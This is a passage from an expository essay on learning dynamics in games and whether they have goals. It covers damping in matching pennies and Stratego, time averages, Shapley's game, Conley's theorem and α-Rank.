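The extra-gradient method is another remedy, and it needs no charge. The players work out where an ordinary step would take them, then step from their present position using the slopes at that predicted point. In matching pennies, this has the same effect as damping with e equal to the step size, so with steps of 0.1 the squared distance shrinks by about 1% per step. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), which discusses zero-sum games more generally, lists this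 method among those whose current strategies converge. It also notes that those of several variants of the replicator-like multiplicative-weights rule do not, and that the best possible speed of convergence is still not fully understood.

### Damping in Stratego

Engineers have a practical reason to prefer convergence. If Ann stopped learning at 70% heads, Bob could win an average of 0.4 pennies per game by always showing heads, but if she stopped at 50%, he could not win on average with any strategy. Averaging a player's past strategies is one solution in small games but is difficult with neural networks. Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, therefore looked for a way to make the current strategy converge. They first extended the recurrence theorem to games with a sequence of moves and hidden information, such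 as poker.

They then changed the rewards so that each player loses some reward for using an action more often than a reference strategy does, and the opponent gains the same amount. The game remains zero-sum, but the quantity that was constant in the recurrence proof now falls until the players reach the equilibrium of the altered game.

The equilibrium with the penalty can differ from the original one. One of their examples is a biased version of matching pennies in which the first player wins 10 if both show tails, wins 1 if both show heads, and loses 1 otherwise. In the original equilibrium, both players show heads 84.6% of the time. With a penalty of strength 1 for departing from a 50% reference, the first player settles at 67.5% heads and the second at 90.2%.

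Perolat and colleagues fix this by taking the strategies the players have reached as the new reference and repeating the process. They prove that the references converge to the original equilibrium. In the biased game, the relative entropy between the original equilibrium and the reference, summed over both players, falls from 0.53 to 0.092, then 0.025, then 0.008 over three rounds. This sum is a Lyapunov function across rounds, and a different one falls within each round.

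DeepMind's DeepNash system applied this method with a neural network to Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose types the opponent cannot see. It learned from scratch by self-play and did not search ahead during games. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform.

Strong human players remained ahead at Stratego until Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Ataraxos uses strong damping and large updates early in training, then reduces both together, because updates that are too large for the damping can lead to cycling or chaos. The step-size threshold in matching pennies is a simple case of the same problem. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the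 most decorated Stratego player. It also searches during play, so the result is not evidence about damping alone. But Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in an opponent that did not adapt to him, so the match was a good test of whether its strategy is hard to exploit.

Careful damping may not be essential for strong play. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play a real-time strategy game using plain policy-gradient self-play, which makes actions that led to wins more likely. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. They found it best to deploy a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest weights.

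### Newer routes to convergence

Several recent results show that convergence depends on the learning rule and on what the players can observe. *The Harder Path* (2026) studies players who see only the payoffs of the actions they take. It uses a damping term much like that of Perolat and colleagues and reports the same trade-off, in which stronger damping gives faster convergence but to a slightly different equilibrium.

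Regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better in the past, can fail to settle even in games with three actions per player. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that one variant converges to a single Nash equilibrium in every zero-sum game with a finite payoff table. After an initial period, the remaining gap to equilibrium shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. Earlier proofs of such a rate for regret matching needed restarts or altered payoffs.

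Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, use a rule from the mid-twentieth century, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. Players move probability only towards actions that earn more than their current average. In matching pennies, the equations near the equilibrium are approximately

x' = −y − 4x|y|, y' = x − 4y|x|.

The rule therefore has built-in damping, which weakens as the players approach the equilibrium. If g and k are the amounts that Ann and Bob could gain by switching to their better action, then (g² + k²)/2 falls at the rate g³ + k³. This quantity is a strict Lyapunov function, and an observer can calculate it from the payoffs and current strategies without knowing the equilibrium. It is zero exactly when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. With noisy payoffs, Zhang and Stella prove only that the players get close to equilibrium, within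 a margin that depends on the noise.

### Can so small a change create a goal?

By the Lyapunov and attractor criteria, the pair has no goal in the ideal continuous game. With simultaneous steps its goal is to stay away from the equilibrium, and with slightly more damping its goal is to reach it. Neither Ann's nor Bob's aims change across the three cases, apart from a charge of a small fraction of a penny. We can't defend these results by saying that opposed players have no common goal, because Ann and Bob are almost as opposed with damping as without it.

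A supporter of the criteria could reply that small causes often have large effects in the long run, just as water slightly below freezing point ends up in a very different state from water slightly above it. On this view, the ideal case with exact conservation is too easily disturbed to matter, since almost any real process will spiral in or out.

The criteria consider only where a process ends up, but real training runs are finite. If both pairs start 0.2 from the equilibrium, the pair with e = 0.04 is about 0.213 away after one turn, and the pair with e = 0.06 is about 0.188 away. Someone who watched a single turn would see much the same chase in both cases. The difference in the eventual outcome also comes from the charge, the step size and the order of moves, which have little to do with winning pennies.

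Before they added any damping, engineers already wanted a strategy that was hard to exploit. On this view, undamped self-play missed the engineers' goal, just as the poorly damped light-chasing machine of Rosenblueth and colleagues missed its target, and damping allowed self-play to reach that goal. This account fits the usual meaning of a goal better than the claim that the goal appeared at e = 0.05, but it relies on what the engineers wanted and not on the dynamics.

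Grading goal-directedness by how quickly the pair recovers from a disturbance would remove the sudden change without referring to anyone's intentions. With steps of 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium takes about 8,000 steps to halve at e = 0.051, but about 7 at e = 1. A tiny increase in damping past the threshold would then add only a tiny degree of goal-directedness. The undamped continuous pair would still score zero because it never returns to its old circle after a disturbance, even though its average position over each turn is exactly the equilibrium.

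## Average behaviour in matching pennies and Shapley's game

Under the time-average criterion, a process is goal-directed if the average of a chosen quantity, such as the state or a player's payoff, over a time T tends to the same target as T grows, from every start in a broad set. Disturbances must also leave the target unchanged. By this criterion, the goal of Ann and Bob's learning would be the equilibrium they circle.

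The two learners meet this criterion for the state. Since x' = −y, the average of Bob's deviation y from time 0 to time T is

(x(0) − x(T))/T,

which tends to zero because x is bounded. Since y' = x, Ann's average deviation tends to zero in the same way. If the pair starts 0.2 from the equilibrium, both averages are within 0.01 of it after 40 units of time, or about six turns.

A push permanently moves the pair to a different circle, but all the circles have the same centre, so the long-run average stays at 50% heads for each player. The average therefore has the persistence and plasticity that the state lacks. But this persistence is trivial, because nothing that happens in a limited time, even a century of one-sided play, can change an average over unlimited time.

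### From low regret to equilibrium

A more general argument covers other learning rules and other zero-sum games. A player's regret is the average payoff the best single strategy in hindsight would have earned, minus the average payoff the player earned. Under the rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues study, regret vanishes whatever the opponents do.

Suppose Ann has won u per game on average, with regret R, and Bob has won −u, with regret S. Ann's winnings are linear in Bob's probabilities, so a fixed strategy earns her the same on average against his actual play as against his average strategy. Her best reply to his average strategy would therefore earn u + R, and his best reply to hers would earn −u + S. If both used their average strategies, Ann would win some amount w per game and Bob would win −w. Ann could then gain u + R − w by switching to her best reply, and Bob could gain −u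 + S + w. Neither gain is negative, and together they equal R + S. If both regrets tend to zero, both gains do too, so the average strategies approach equilibrium.

The cancellation works only because one player wins what the other loses. In other games, low regret guarantees only that the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a random device picks everyone's actions, and no player would do better by ignoring it and committing to one action in advance. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), one learning rule brings the possible gain from such a commitment below ε in a number of steps proportional to (log m)/ε², if each player has at most m actions. But the guarantee can be weak because, as *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) points out, some of these equilibria consist entirely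 of actions that are worse than an available alternative whatever the opponents do.

### What an average can hide

The frictionless pendulum passes the same test, because its average position is the bottom of its arc even if repeated pushes keep widening its swings. The time-average criterion therefore counts the pendulum as goal-directed, although it has no goal and the attractor and Lyapunov criteria exclude it.

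Bedau's account includes the phrase "oscillate around their goals", which let the pendulum qualify, because not every system that maintains a goal state does so successfully. This allowance is sensible, but the phrase can mean either that the system stays near the goal or only that its swings are centred on the goal. The average criterion tests only whether the swings are centred on the goal. A mammal would die if the water content of its blood alternated between 80% and 100%, even though the average would be the healthy 90%.

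*Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) analyses a traffic model in which the same problem arises. A large population of drivers repeatedly chooses between two roads, and the delay on each road is proportional to the number of drivers on it. After each round, drivers shift towards the road that had the shorter delay. If x is the share on the first road and b is its equilibrium share, the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x) changes at each step by −a(x − b), where a grows with the population and the speed of learning. The sum of the deviations x − b therefore stays bounded, and the average share tends to b, even when the shares change chaotically.

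Suppose the roads are equally good, so b = ½. The equilibrium attracts the population if a is below 8. At a = 16, the population eventually alternates between about 98% on one road and about 98% on the other. The average split equals the equilibrium split, but the average total cost is about 1.9 times the equilibrium cost. Bielawski and colleagues prove that the average total cost in this game is never below its equilibrium value, and that long-run regret is lowest when the drivers stay at the equilibrium.

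Their paper also uses natural measures, which put the average criterion in its most general form. A natural measure is a probability distribution over states that describes how much time the process spends in each region in the long run, for typical starting points in some open set. It takes the place of an attracting fixed point when the state never settles. For some settings of the traffic model, two natural measures coexist, and the starting point determines which one applies. The average split is b under both, but the average cost can differ.

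This generality makes the criterion more permissive. A process with a natural measure has a definite long-run average for every continuous quantity, including the cube of x and the cosine of x, so it would have infinitely many goals if each average counted as one. Noisy training with a steady distribution usually has such averages too.

### Steps, records and weights

With discrete steps, even the state's average can fail to settle. When Ann and Bob update simultaneously with steps of 0.1, the average of y over n steps is (x₀ − xₙ)/(0.1n). The distance from the equilibrium grows exponentially, so it eventually grows faster than n. If x and y are unbounded, as when they are weights rather than probabilities, the averages get closer to zero at first but later swing more and more widely. For a pair that starts 0.2 from the equilibrium, the swings reach about 21 after 2,000 steps.

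Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that the usual guarantee of vanishing regret in discrete time requires shrinking steps. If the steps are fixed at 0.1 and probabilities are cut off at 0 and 1, each player's long-run regret is at most 0.05 pennies per game, by a standard bound. By the argument above, the two average deviations then sum to at most 0.05. So average behaviour stays close to the equilibrium, although by the attractor criterion the pair's goal is to stay away from it.

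Ann and Bob never both play 50% heads at the same moment, so someone has to compute the average before anyone can use it. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues observe that a person running a simulation can do this afterwards. A biologist would need a long record, and the average would still not describe the population at any particular time. Averaging over many separate populations can replace this record only if the dynamics mix them well or their starting states are suitably spread out. If a thousand copies of Ann and Bob start at the same point, they cycle together, so their average cycles too.

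Lechon-Alonso and colleagues conclude that recurrent dynamics "do not satisfy any notion of directed learning". That is too strong if falling regret counts as a direction. But regret depends on the whole history of play, so two pairs of players can be at the same point on the same circle with different regrets. The fall in regret can therefore be described as a property of the current state only if the state includes a record of past payoffs.

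A player can use an average strategy by picking a past moment at random before each game and playing the strategy from that moment. With neural networks, this means storing many old copies. Averaging the copies' weights needs only one network, but it does not average their behaviour. Suppose a network with a single weight w plays heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Weights of 0 and 4 give probabilities of 50% and 98%, which average 74%, but the average weight of 2 gives 88%.

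A network with averaged weights can behave very differently from the networks that were averaged. If a network multiplies its input by two weights in succession, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (0, 0), returns zero for every input. The network that beat the strongest human players of Generals.io used a running average of its weights. Such averages probably work because they combine recent weights that lie close together, where the network's behaviour is nearly linear in its weights. That success is therefore little evidence for averaging over a whole run in which the weights circle.

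### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that even average strategies can fail to converge. He studied fictitious play, a learning rule in which each player always chooses the action that would do best against the opponent's past choices, all counted equally. Julia Robinson had proved that average strategies under this rule converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and some theorists had conjectured that they would do so in every game.

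In Shapley's example, two players, Carol and Dave, each choose 1, 2 or 3. Carol gets a point if the numbers match. Dave gets a point if his number is one below hers, counting 3 as one below 1. Otherwise nobody scores. The only equilibrium is for both to choose each number a third of the time.

Suppose Carol and Dave both start with 1. Dave does better against 1 by choosing 3, so he switches. Carol follows him to 3 once it has become common enough in his record, and Dave then moves to 2. The pair passes through the choices (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 1), with Carol's number first, and then starts again. Each run of identical choices lasts longer than the one before because it has to outweigh a longer record. Eventually, each run is about 1.466 times as long as the last, where 1.466 is the solution of θ³ − θ² = 1. A full cycle of six runs therefore takes about 9.9 times as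 long as the previous cycle.

The laps lengthen so quickly that the latest runs always make up a large part of the record, so the share of each number in a player's past choices swings between about 13% and 59% forever. Shapley proved that play never settles in a class of games defined only by the order in which players rank the outcomes, so the lack of convergence does not depend on these particular payoffs.

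Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, explain when this happens. They describe a cycle by a matrix that converts the players' accumulated payoffs at the start of one lap into those at the start of the next. If the cycle is stable, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is greater than 1, and the laps lengthen by that factor. The eigenvalue exceeds 1 because learning conserves volume, which also made it recurrent in matching pennies. If nearby trajectories close in on a single direction in the space of accumulated payoffs, they must spread out along it.

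Stable cycles with more than four steps lengthen, and their average strategies do not converge to equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that these cycles are stable under the replicator dynamics. The four-step cycle in matching pennies behaves differently. Its matrix returns every trajectory to where it was, so the laps stay the same length and the average strategies converge, but the cycle does not attract nearby trajectories. For learning of this kind, the stability that makes a cycle look like a goal also prevents its average strategies from converging.

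At every step of the cycle in Shapley's game, exactly one player scores, so together the players earn 1 point per round, compared with ⅔ at the equilibrium. Each player's average payoff keeps swinging between about 0.41 and 0.59 points, always above the equilibrium payoff of ⅓. Ostrovski and van Strien (2013) show in *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* that regret vanishes in every two-player game when fictitious play runs in continuous time. Regret and total payoff therefore meet the average criterion in Shapley's game, while the strategies and the individual payoffs do not.

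*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* warns that the opposite can also happen: average strategies under fictitious play can converge while the players' moves remain coordinated, so that actual payoffs have the wrong average. Suppose two people each choose the left or right door and succeed only if they choose different ones. Both start with the left door, and each chooses it again whenever the other has chosen both doors equally often. They then both go left, both go right, and keep alternating. Each chooses each door half the time, as in an equilibrium where they would succeed in half the rounds, but they never succeed. Measuring regret reveals the problem, since either of them would have succeeded half the time by always using one door.

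### Forgetting

Shapley's result depends on players giving equal weight to all past rounds. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, study players who discount older rounds by a factor δ for each round that has passed. Their beliefs still cycle, but the cycles no longer lengthen, so average play can settle. In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, average play approaches about 29%, 34% and 37% as δ approaches 1, while the equilibrium frequencies are about 28%, 31% and 41%.

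By the average criterion, these players therefore have a goal if they forget slowly but not if they have perfect memory, even though the payoffs are the same in both cases. That goal is different from the equilibrium. In this game, the goal frequencies are close enough to the equilibrium frequencies for an experimenter to confuse them, but Benaïm and colleagues also identify games in which they are far apart.

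*A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports an experiment in which fixed pairs of people repeatedly played one of two games with three choices each. Learning theory predicted a stable equilibrium in one game and, if payoffs were high enough, an unstable one in the other. Average play was close to equilibrium in every version, despite strong cycles. Someone who saw only the averages could have wrongly concluded that play had settled at equilibrium.

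### A cycle that beats the equilibrium

A cycle can give players far higher payoffs than the equilibrium. *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) describes a game with three players in a circle, each of whom tries to differ from the player before. A player gets 0 for matching the previous player, 1 for showing heads against tails, and a larger amount M for showing tails against heads. At the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/(M + 1), and the three players' total payoff is 3M/(M + 1), which is always less than 3.

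Under the replicator dynamics, play approaches a cycle through the six outcomes in which two players match and the third differs, unless all three start with the same probability of playing heads. In each outcome, the players earn M, 1 and 0 in some order. With M = 9, their total payoff approaches 10, the most the game allows, compared with 2.7 at the equilibrium. The proof is difficult because no single function is known to improve throughout, so Kleinberg and colleagues use total payoff where it is low and a different function where it is high.

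The average total payoff settles, but the way it is divided among the players keeps changing. With M = 9, Biggar and Papadimitriou's method gives laps each about 1,000 times as long as the last. At the end of one of the longer stays, about 89% of all play so far has been at a single outcome, where one player earns 9, another 1 and the third nothing. The average total payoff is then close to 10, but the third player has received little of it and so has little reason to regard it as a shared achievement.

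### Which average, and chosen by whom?

The high total also depends on how one describes the payoffs. Suppose each player in the circle with M = 9 pays a fine of 20 whenever the player before them shows heads. No player can affect their own fine, so the fines change nobody's incentives and learning follows the same path. With the fines, the players lose a total of 3.3 per round at the equilibrium and at least 10 on the cycle, where one or two players show heads in every round.

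Ostrovski and van Strien prove a similar result for two-player games. If such a game has only one equilibrium, and both players use every action in it, one can change the payoffs so that fictitious play follows the same paths but earns both players more than the equilibrium does. They also find a game in which the typical cycle gives both players less than the equilibrium at all times, though they believe such games are rare. We therefore cannot tell from the motion of the strategies whether a cycle is a success.

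People affected by a process may also disagree about which total to count. Ligett and Piliouras describe a market in *Beating the Best Nash without Regret* in which two sellers compete on price. At equilibrium they make no profit, but sellers who learn with low regret can make substantial profits. If we count only the sellers' payoffs, this looks like cooperation towards a goal, but their customers pay higher prices as a result.

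Regret is a better candidate for an individual player's goal. It uses only that player's payoffs, and some learning rules keep it low against any opponent, so it survives changes in the surroundings as well as pushes to the state. But someone still has to specify the payoff. In a small swing, a pendulum's angle θ changes at the rate v. Suppose we assign the angle a payoff of θv. The slope of this payoff with respect to θ is v, so the angle follows its own gradient exactly as Ann does. Compared with staying at any fixed angle p, its average regret is

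[p(θ(T) − θ(0)) − (θ(T)² − θ(0)²)/2]/T,

which tends to zero as long as the swings stay bounded, however v behaves. The pendulum thus has vanishing regret for a payoff that nobody has any reason to give it. Ann's payoff is different because the rules of the game fix it before she starts to learn.

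## Conley's theorem and α-Rank: a Lyapunov function for every game

Ann and Bob's learning has no strict Lyapunov function for any target set smaller than the whole state space, because the players keep returning to earlier states. But in 1978 the mathematician Charles Conley published a theorem that every process of this kind has a Lyapunov function in a broader sense. His targets include fixed points, cycles, and larger sets that he defined by allowing small errors.

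### Getting back with small errors

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) explains chain recurrence with an example. A programmer simulates a process on a computer that rounds its results, and an opponent controls the rounding. Every so often, the opponent may shift the state by up to some small distance ε. A state is chain recurrent if the opponent can bring the simulation back to it however small ε is and however long the opponent has to wait between shifts. Without the waiting time, the opponent could push the state anywhere by shifting it continually.

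Under x' = −x, the rule for the cooling coffee, a gap of 1 degree shrinks much faster than shifts of 0.01 can restore it, so only 0 is chain recurrent. A frictionless pendulum returns to every state without help, so all its states are chain recurrent. The opponent can also move it between orbits, for example by widening its swing from 0.1 to 0.2 radians with a hundred shifts of 0.001.

A state can be chain recurrent even if the undisturbed process never returns to it. The dial hand that obeys θ' = 1 − cos θ settles at 0, but a tiny shift past 0 sends it round again, so every position on the dial is chain recurrent.

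Two chain recurrent states belong to the same chain component if the opponent can take the simulation from each to the other. The coffee's only component is the point 0, and the dial's is the whole circle. For a frictionless pendulum, all the swings up to any given size form a single component.

Franks (2017), in *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions*, proves a general version of the pendulum result for processes that run in steps. If a process preserves volume in a bounded, connected space, Poincaré's recurrence theorem applies and small shifts complete each return, so every state is chain recurrent. States that the opponent can connect with shifts smaller than ε form open sets. A connected space cannot split into several separate open sets, so there is only one component.

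### The theorem

A complete Lyapunov function is a continuous function that falls along every trajectory outside the chain recurrent states. It is constant on each chain component and has different values on different components, and these values cannot fill an interval. Conley's theorem states that every flow on a compact space has such a function. A flow is a continuous motion in which the present state determines the whole future and past. The players' probabilities in a game always form a compact space, so the theorem applies to every flow on that space.

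Franks's proof, again for processes that run in steps, builds the function out of attractors. Each attractor has a dual repeller, the set of states from which the process never approaches it. Franks first defines a function that is 0 on the attractor, 1 on the repeller and in between elsewhere, according to the distances to the two sets. He then replaces its value at each state with the highest value it will have from then on, so that the function never rises as the process runs. Taking a weighted average over the future makes the function strictly decrease at states outside both sets. There are at most countably many attractors, so he lists them and adds up their functions with weights 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on.

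For example, the rule x' = x − x³ on the interval from −1 to 1 has three chain components, the points −1, 0 and 1. If we list the attractor {1} first, {−1} second and the pair {−1, 1} third, the sum is about 0.96 at 0, 0.67 at −1 and 0.22 at 1. It falls along every trajectory from near 0 to either end. If we swap {1} and {−1} in the list, the values at the two ends also swap. The dynamics therefore give no reason to treat 1 as a better outcome than −1, even though their values differ.

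Every process satisfies the weakest form of the Lyapunov criterion, because a constant function never rises. Conley's theorem shows that every flow on a compact space also has a complete Lyapunov function, so requiring one excludes none of these flows. The criterion must require a complete Lyapunov function that is not constant. Requiring only a non-constant function that never rises would be too weak, because the energy of a frictionless pendulum meets that requirement. The energy is not a complete Lyapunov function, since it has different values at states in the same component.

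On a connected space, the amended criterion excludes exactly the processes in which every state is chain recurrent. These include a process in which nothing moves, because repeated shifts can carry it from any state to any other.

### Two games under replicator dynamics

Under replicator dynamics, the probability p of an action changes at the rate p' = p(u − ū), where u is the action's current payoff and ū is the player's average payoff. If the player has two actions with payoffs u₁ and u₂, the probability a of the first changes at the rate a' = a(1 − a)(u₁ − u₂).

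In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Let a and b be the players' probabilities of cooperating. Defecting earns the first player 1 + b more than cooperating, so

a' = −a(1 − a)(1 + b), b' = −b(1 − b)(1 + a).

The function 2a + b falls everywhere in the square of possible strategies except at the four corners, where each player has settled on one action. These corners are the chain components. The function's values there differ (3 at mutual cooperation, 2 and 1 where only one player cooperates, and 0 at mutual defection), so it is a complete Lyapunov function. If neither player starts out certain to cooperate, play ends at mutual defection. If both start at 90% cooperation, both are down to 10% after about 3 units of time, and each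 player's average payoff has fallen from 2.89 to 1.29.

The players' total payoff, 2 + 3a + 3b − 2ab, also falls everywhere except at the corners. It is therefore a strict Lyapunov function with the corners as its target set, and by the Lyapunov criterion we could equally well describe the pair as pursuing a low total payoff. The pair is persistent, since it returns to mutual defection after any small push. But mutual defection is more naturally described as a trap than as a shared goal, because both players would prefer mutual cooperation and each defects only because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does.

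In matching pennies, the replicator dynamics follow closed loops around the equilibrium, and small shifts can move play from each loop to the next. On the border of the square, play moves along an edge to a corner and stops, and a small shift starts it along the next edge. The whole square is therefore one component, so every complete Lyapunov function is constant and Conley's theorem provides no target.

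*The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (Biggar and Shames, 2022) extends this result to many other games. The response graph of a game has a node for each combination of actions, with an arrow from one node to another if one player can move from the first to the second without earning less. If every node can be reached from every other by following arrows, all the strategies in the game form a single component. This is true of matching pennies, where the arrows form a cycle. The sizes of the payoffs do not matter, so the result still holds if Bob wins ten pennies for matching on heads and only one for matching on tails.

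### Ranking programs by where evolution spends its time

Omidshafiei and colleagues, from DeepMind and academia, introduced α-Rank in 2019 to compare game-playing programs. A single rating, such as chess's Elo score, cannot represent a cycle in which program A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The researchers treated each program as an action in a larger game, with win rates as payoffs, and looked at what replicator dynamics would do in the long run.

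Omidshafiei and colleagues were interested in sink chain components, which the opponent cannot leave for another component with arbitrarily small shifts. Because these components are hard to calculate, the team approximated them with Markov–Conley chains. Each chain is a random walk on a group of nodes in the response graph. Following the arrows can lead from any node in the group to any other, but never out of the group. At each step, the walk stays put or follows an arrow. All strict improvements are equally likely, and moves between equal payoffs are less likely. The team proved that every sink chain component that is asymptotically stable under replicator dynamics contains at least one of these groups.

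A game can have several such groups, and a walk that starts in one never reaches another. α-Rank therefore adds rare mutations. Each player is represented by a population of m copies of the same program, and occasionally one copy changes to a different program. If the new program earns d more than the old one, it takes over the population with probability

(1 − e^(−αd))/(1 − e^(−mαd)).

With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a mutant with an advantage of 1 takes over about 9.6% of the time, one with no advantage 2% of the time, and one with a disadvantage of 1 about 0.07% of the time. As α grows, disadvantaged mutants come to almost never take over, and the process approaches the Markov–Conley chains. A program's score is the share of time the population spends using it.

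Omidshafiei and colleagues tested the method on seven variants of the Go program AlphaGo, and the variant with all three main components received the entire score. They also ranked 56 snapshots of AlphaZero from its chess training. The final snapshot ranked first with a score of 0.39, but one taken 86.4% of the way through ranked above three later ones. Among ten programs for simulated two-against-two football, six had positive scores and there were many cycles. The other tests used small poker games with two to four players.

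In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, players at equilibrium use the three actions with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank gives each action a score of 1/3 when α is large. The scores are equal because each action can replace another and then be replaced by the third, however large the payoffs are. The score is useful for finding out which programs persist, but it is a time average, and Omidshafiei and colleagues write in the α-Rank paper that time averages reveal little about a system's actual behaviour.

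They also remark that every game is a "potential" game if chain recurrent sets replace equilibria as the solution. In an ordinary potential game, a single function tracks the change in payoff whenever any one player switches actions, so it guides the players towards an equilibrium. A complete Lyapunov function similarly guides them towards chain components. The comparison is formally correct but easy to read too much into. In matching pennies this potential is constant, so it gives the players no direction, and in the prisoner's dilemma it leads them to the outcome with the lowest total payoff.

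The approximation behind α-Rank is also imperfect. Biggar and Shames conjectured that the sink groups of the response graph match the sink chain components one to one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved this. Part of their counterexample is a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1, and everyone earns a point if an odd number of players choose 1. Starting from 0, 0, 0, no sequence of improving moves leads to 1, 1, 1, because the first switch already earns everyone the point and any further switch would lose it. But suppose all three choose 1 with the same probability w. Under replicator dynamics,

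w' = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

From just above 0, w rises towards ½ and stops there. A tiny shift past ½ then lets it rise to 1. In the larger game that contains this one, the two outcomes belong to different sink groups, but small errors can move play from the first group to the second. α-Rank's walk on the response graph omits this route because it moves one player at a time between pure strategies.

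### When no dynamics lead to exactly the equilibria

Replicator dynamics can circle or end in a trap, and switching to another learning rule does not always lead to a Nash equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) considers all continuous rules by which the players' present strategies determine their later ones. It counts a rule as successful only if its chain recurrent states are exactly the game's Nash equilibria, and proves that some games have no such rule.

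Their example has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a six-sided loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies. If these were the only chain recurrent states, the loop would attract every other state. But the loop has a hole and the space of strategies has none, so it cannot attract the whole space, just as a limit cycle cannot attract the whole plane. Under any rule that makes the loop an attractor, some starting points never lead to it.

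This game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. Almost any small change to the payoffs leaves a finite number of separate equilibria. For every non-degenerate game, Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works. The players choose one equilibrium in advance and move straight towards it, slowing to a stop if they meet another on the way. Accepting approximate equilibria does not solve the problem in the original game. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no rule has chain recurrent states that are exactly the strategies from which neither player can gain more than 0.09. With a smaller margin, the same is true of a range of games close to it, including non-degenerate ones.

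The theorem does not cover rules that use randomness or the history of play. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that it also depends on a strict definition of convergence. In the degenerate game, the rule of walking straight to one equilibrium reaches an equilibrium from every starting point. It still fails the strict definition because it singles out one point on the loop instead of treating the whole loop as a single target.

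Walking to a known equilibrium is hardly learning, and Biggar and colleagues make this objection precise. The direction in which the rule moves from one point gives us a line on which the equilibrium lies, and they give an efficient method for finding any equilibria on a given line. Calculating a single step of the rule is therefore about as hard as finding the equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient general method for doing that.

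They also consider rules with a Lyapunov function that measures progress towards equilibrium. Suppose one such rule worked in every game, and both its next step and its Lyapunov function were easy to calculate. A computer could then search for equilibria by repeatedly moving to a state with a better value, though it might need an enormous number of steps. Finding equilibria would therefore belong to PLS, the class of problems that such searches can solve. Most researchers believe that finding equilibria is not in PLS.

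This result gives some support to the stricter Lyapunov criterion considered for TD learning, which accepts only functions one can calculate in advance. Conley's theorem guarantees that a complete Lyapunov function exists, but Franks's construction of it uses every attractor and the whole future of each state. A function that an observer can calculate is much harder to obtain. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, such a function is easy to write down, so the stricter criterion would still count the trap as a goal.

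Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, unless finding equilibria is easy, no easily calculated rule can lead to an equilibrium from every start in every game, even if the rule has no Lyapunov function. They left this open in February 2026 and explained why a proof may be difficult. A natural proof would evaluate a supposed rule at various points and use the results to find an equilibrium. But every result could be a tiny step of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which can be calculated without the rule. If finding equilibria is hard, a rule that does converge can be constructed afterwards to match all these results.

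### The chain component as a goal

The invariant-set criterion allowed too many goals, because every range of energies was an invariant set of the frictionless pendulum. Chain components, by contrast, do not overlap, the dynamics alone determine them, and every trajectory in a compact space approaches one. But not all are plausible goals. Mutual cooperation is a chain component of the prisoner's dilemma, although the smallest amount of defection leads away from it. The obvious candidates are the sink components, and the prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual defection. In general, a process can have infinitely many chain components, and none of them need be a sink. Biggar and Shames prove that sinks always exist under replicator dynamics.

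Sink components are most useful in games such as Shapley's, where play never settles and even the average strategies keep changing. Of the nine combinations of numbers that Carol and Dave can choose, six give one of them a point and three give neither a point. The cycle through the six scoring combinations is an attractor of the replicator dynamics. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved this in 2025 using the total probability of those six combinations, which rises whenever it is close enough to 1 but still below it. The component therefore gives the process a definite target, which is to avoid the combinations in which nobody scores.

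It can also be far too large. Suppose Ann has a third action in matching pennies, showing tails and paying a fine of half a penny. Plain tails always earns her half a penny more, so under replicator dynamics the ratio of fined tails to plain tails shrinks as e^(−t/2). If she starts with any probability of plain tails, her probability of paying the fine falls to zero in the long run. Yet the whole space is one chain component, because chains allow small jumps. When both players are almost certain to show heads, a small jump can replace Ann's tiny probability of plain tails with an equally tiny probability of fined tails. The probability of fined tails then grows, because against heads it earns more than heads does.

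If the fine were more than two pennies, fined tails would also be worse than heads whatever Bob did, and the sink component would exclude it. Ann learns to avoid the fine whether it is small or large, but only the large one affects the component. Biggar and Papadimitriou's paper uses an example similar to the small fine to argue that predictions of play may need a weaker notion of convergence. The ratio of fined to plain tails falls steadily, but it cannot be extended continuously to the states where Ann uses neither, and Conley's theorem requires a function that is continuous there too.

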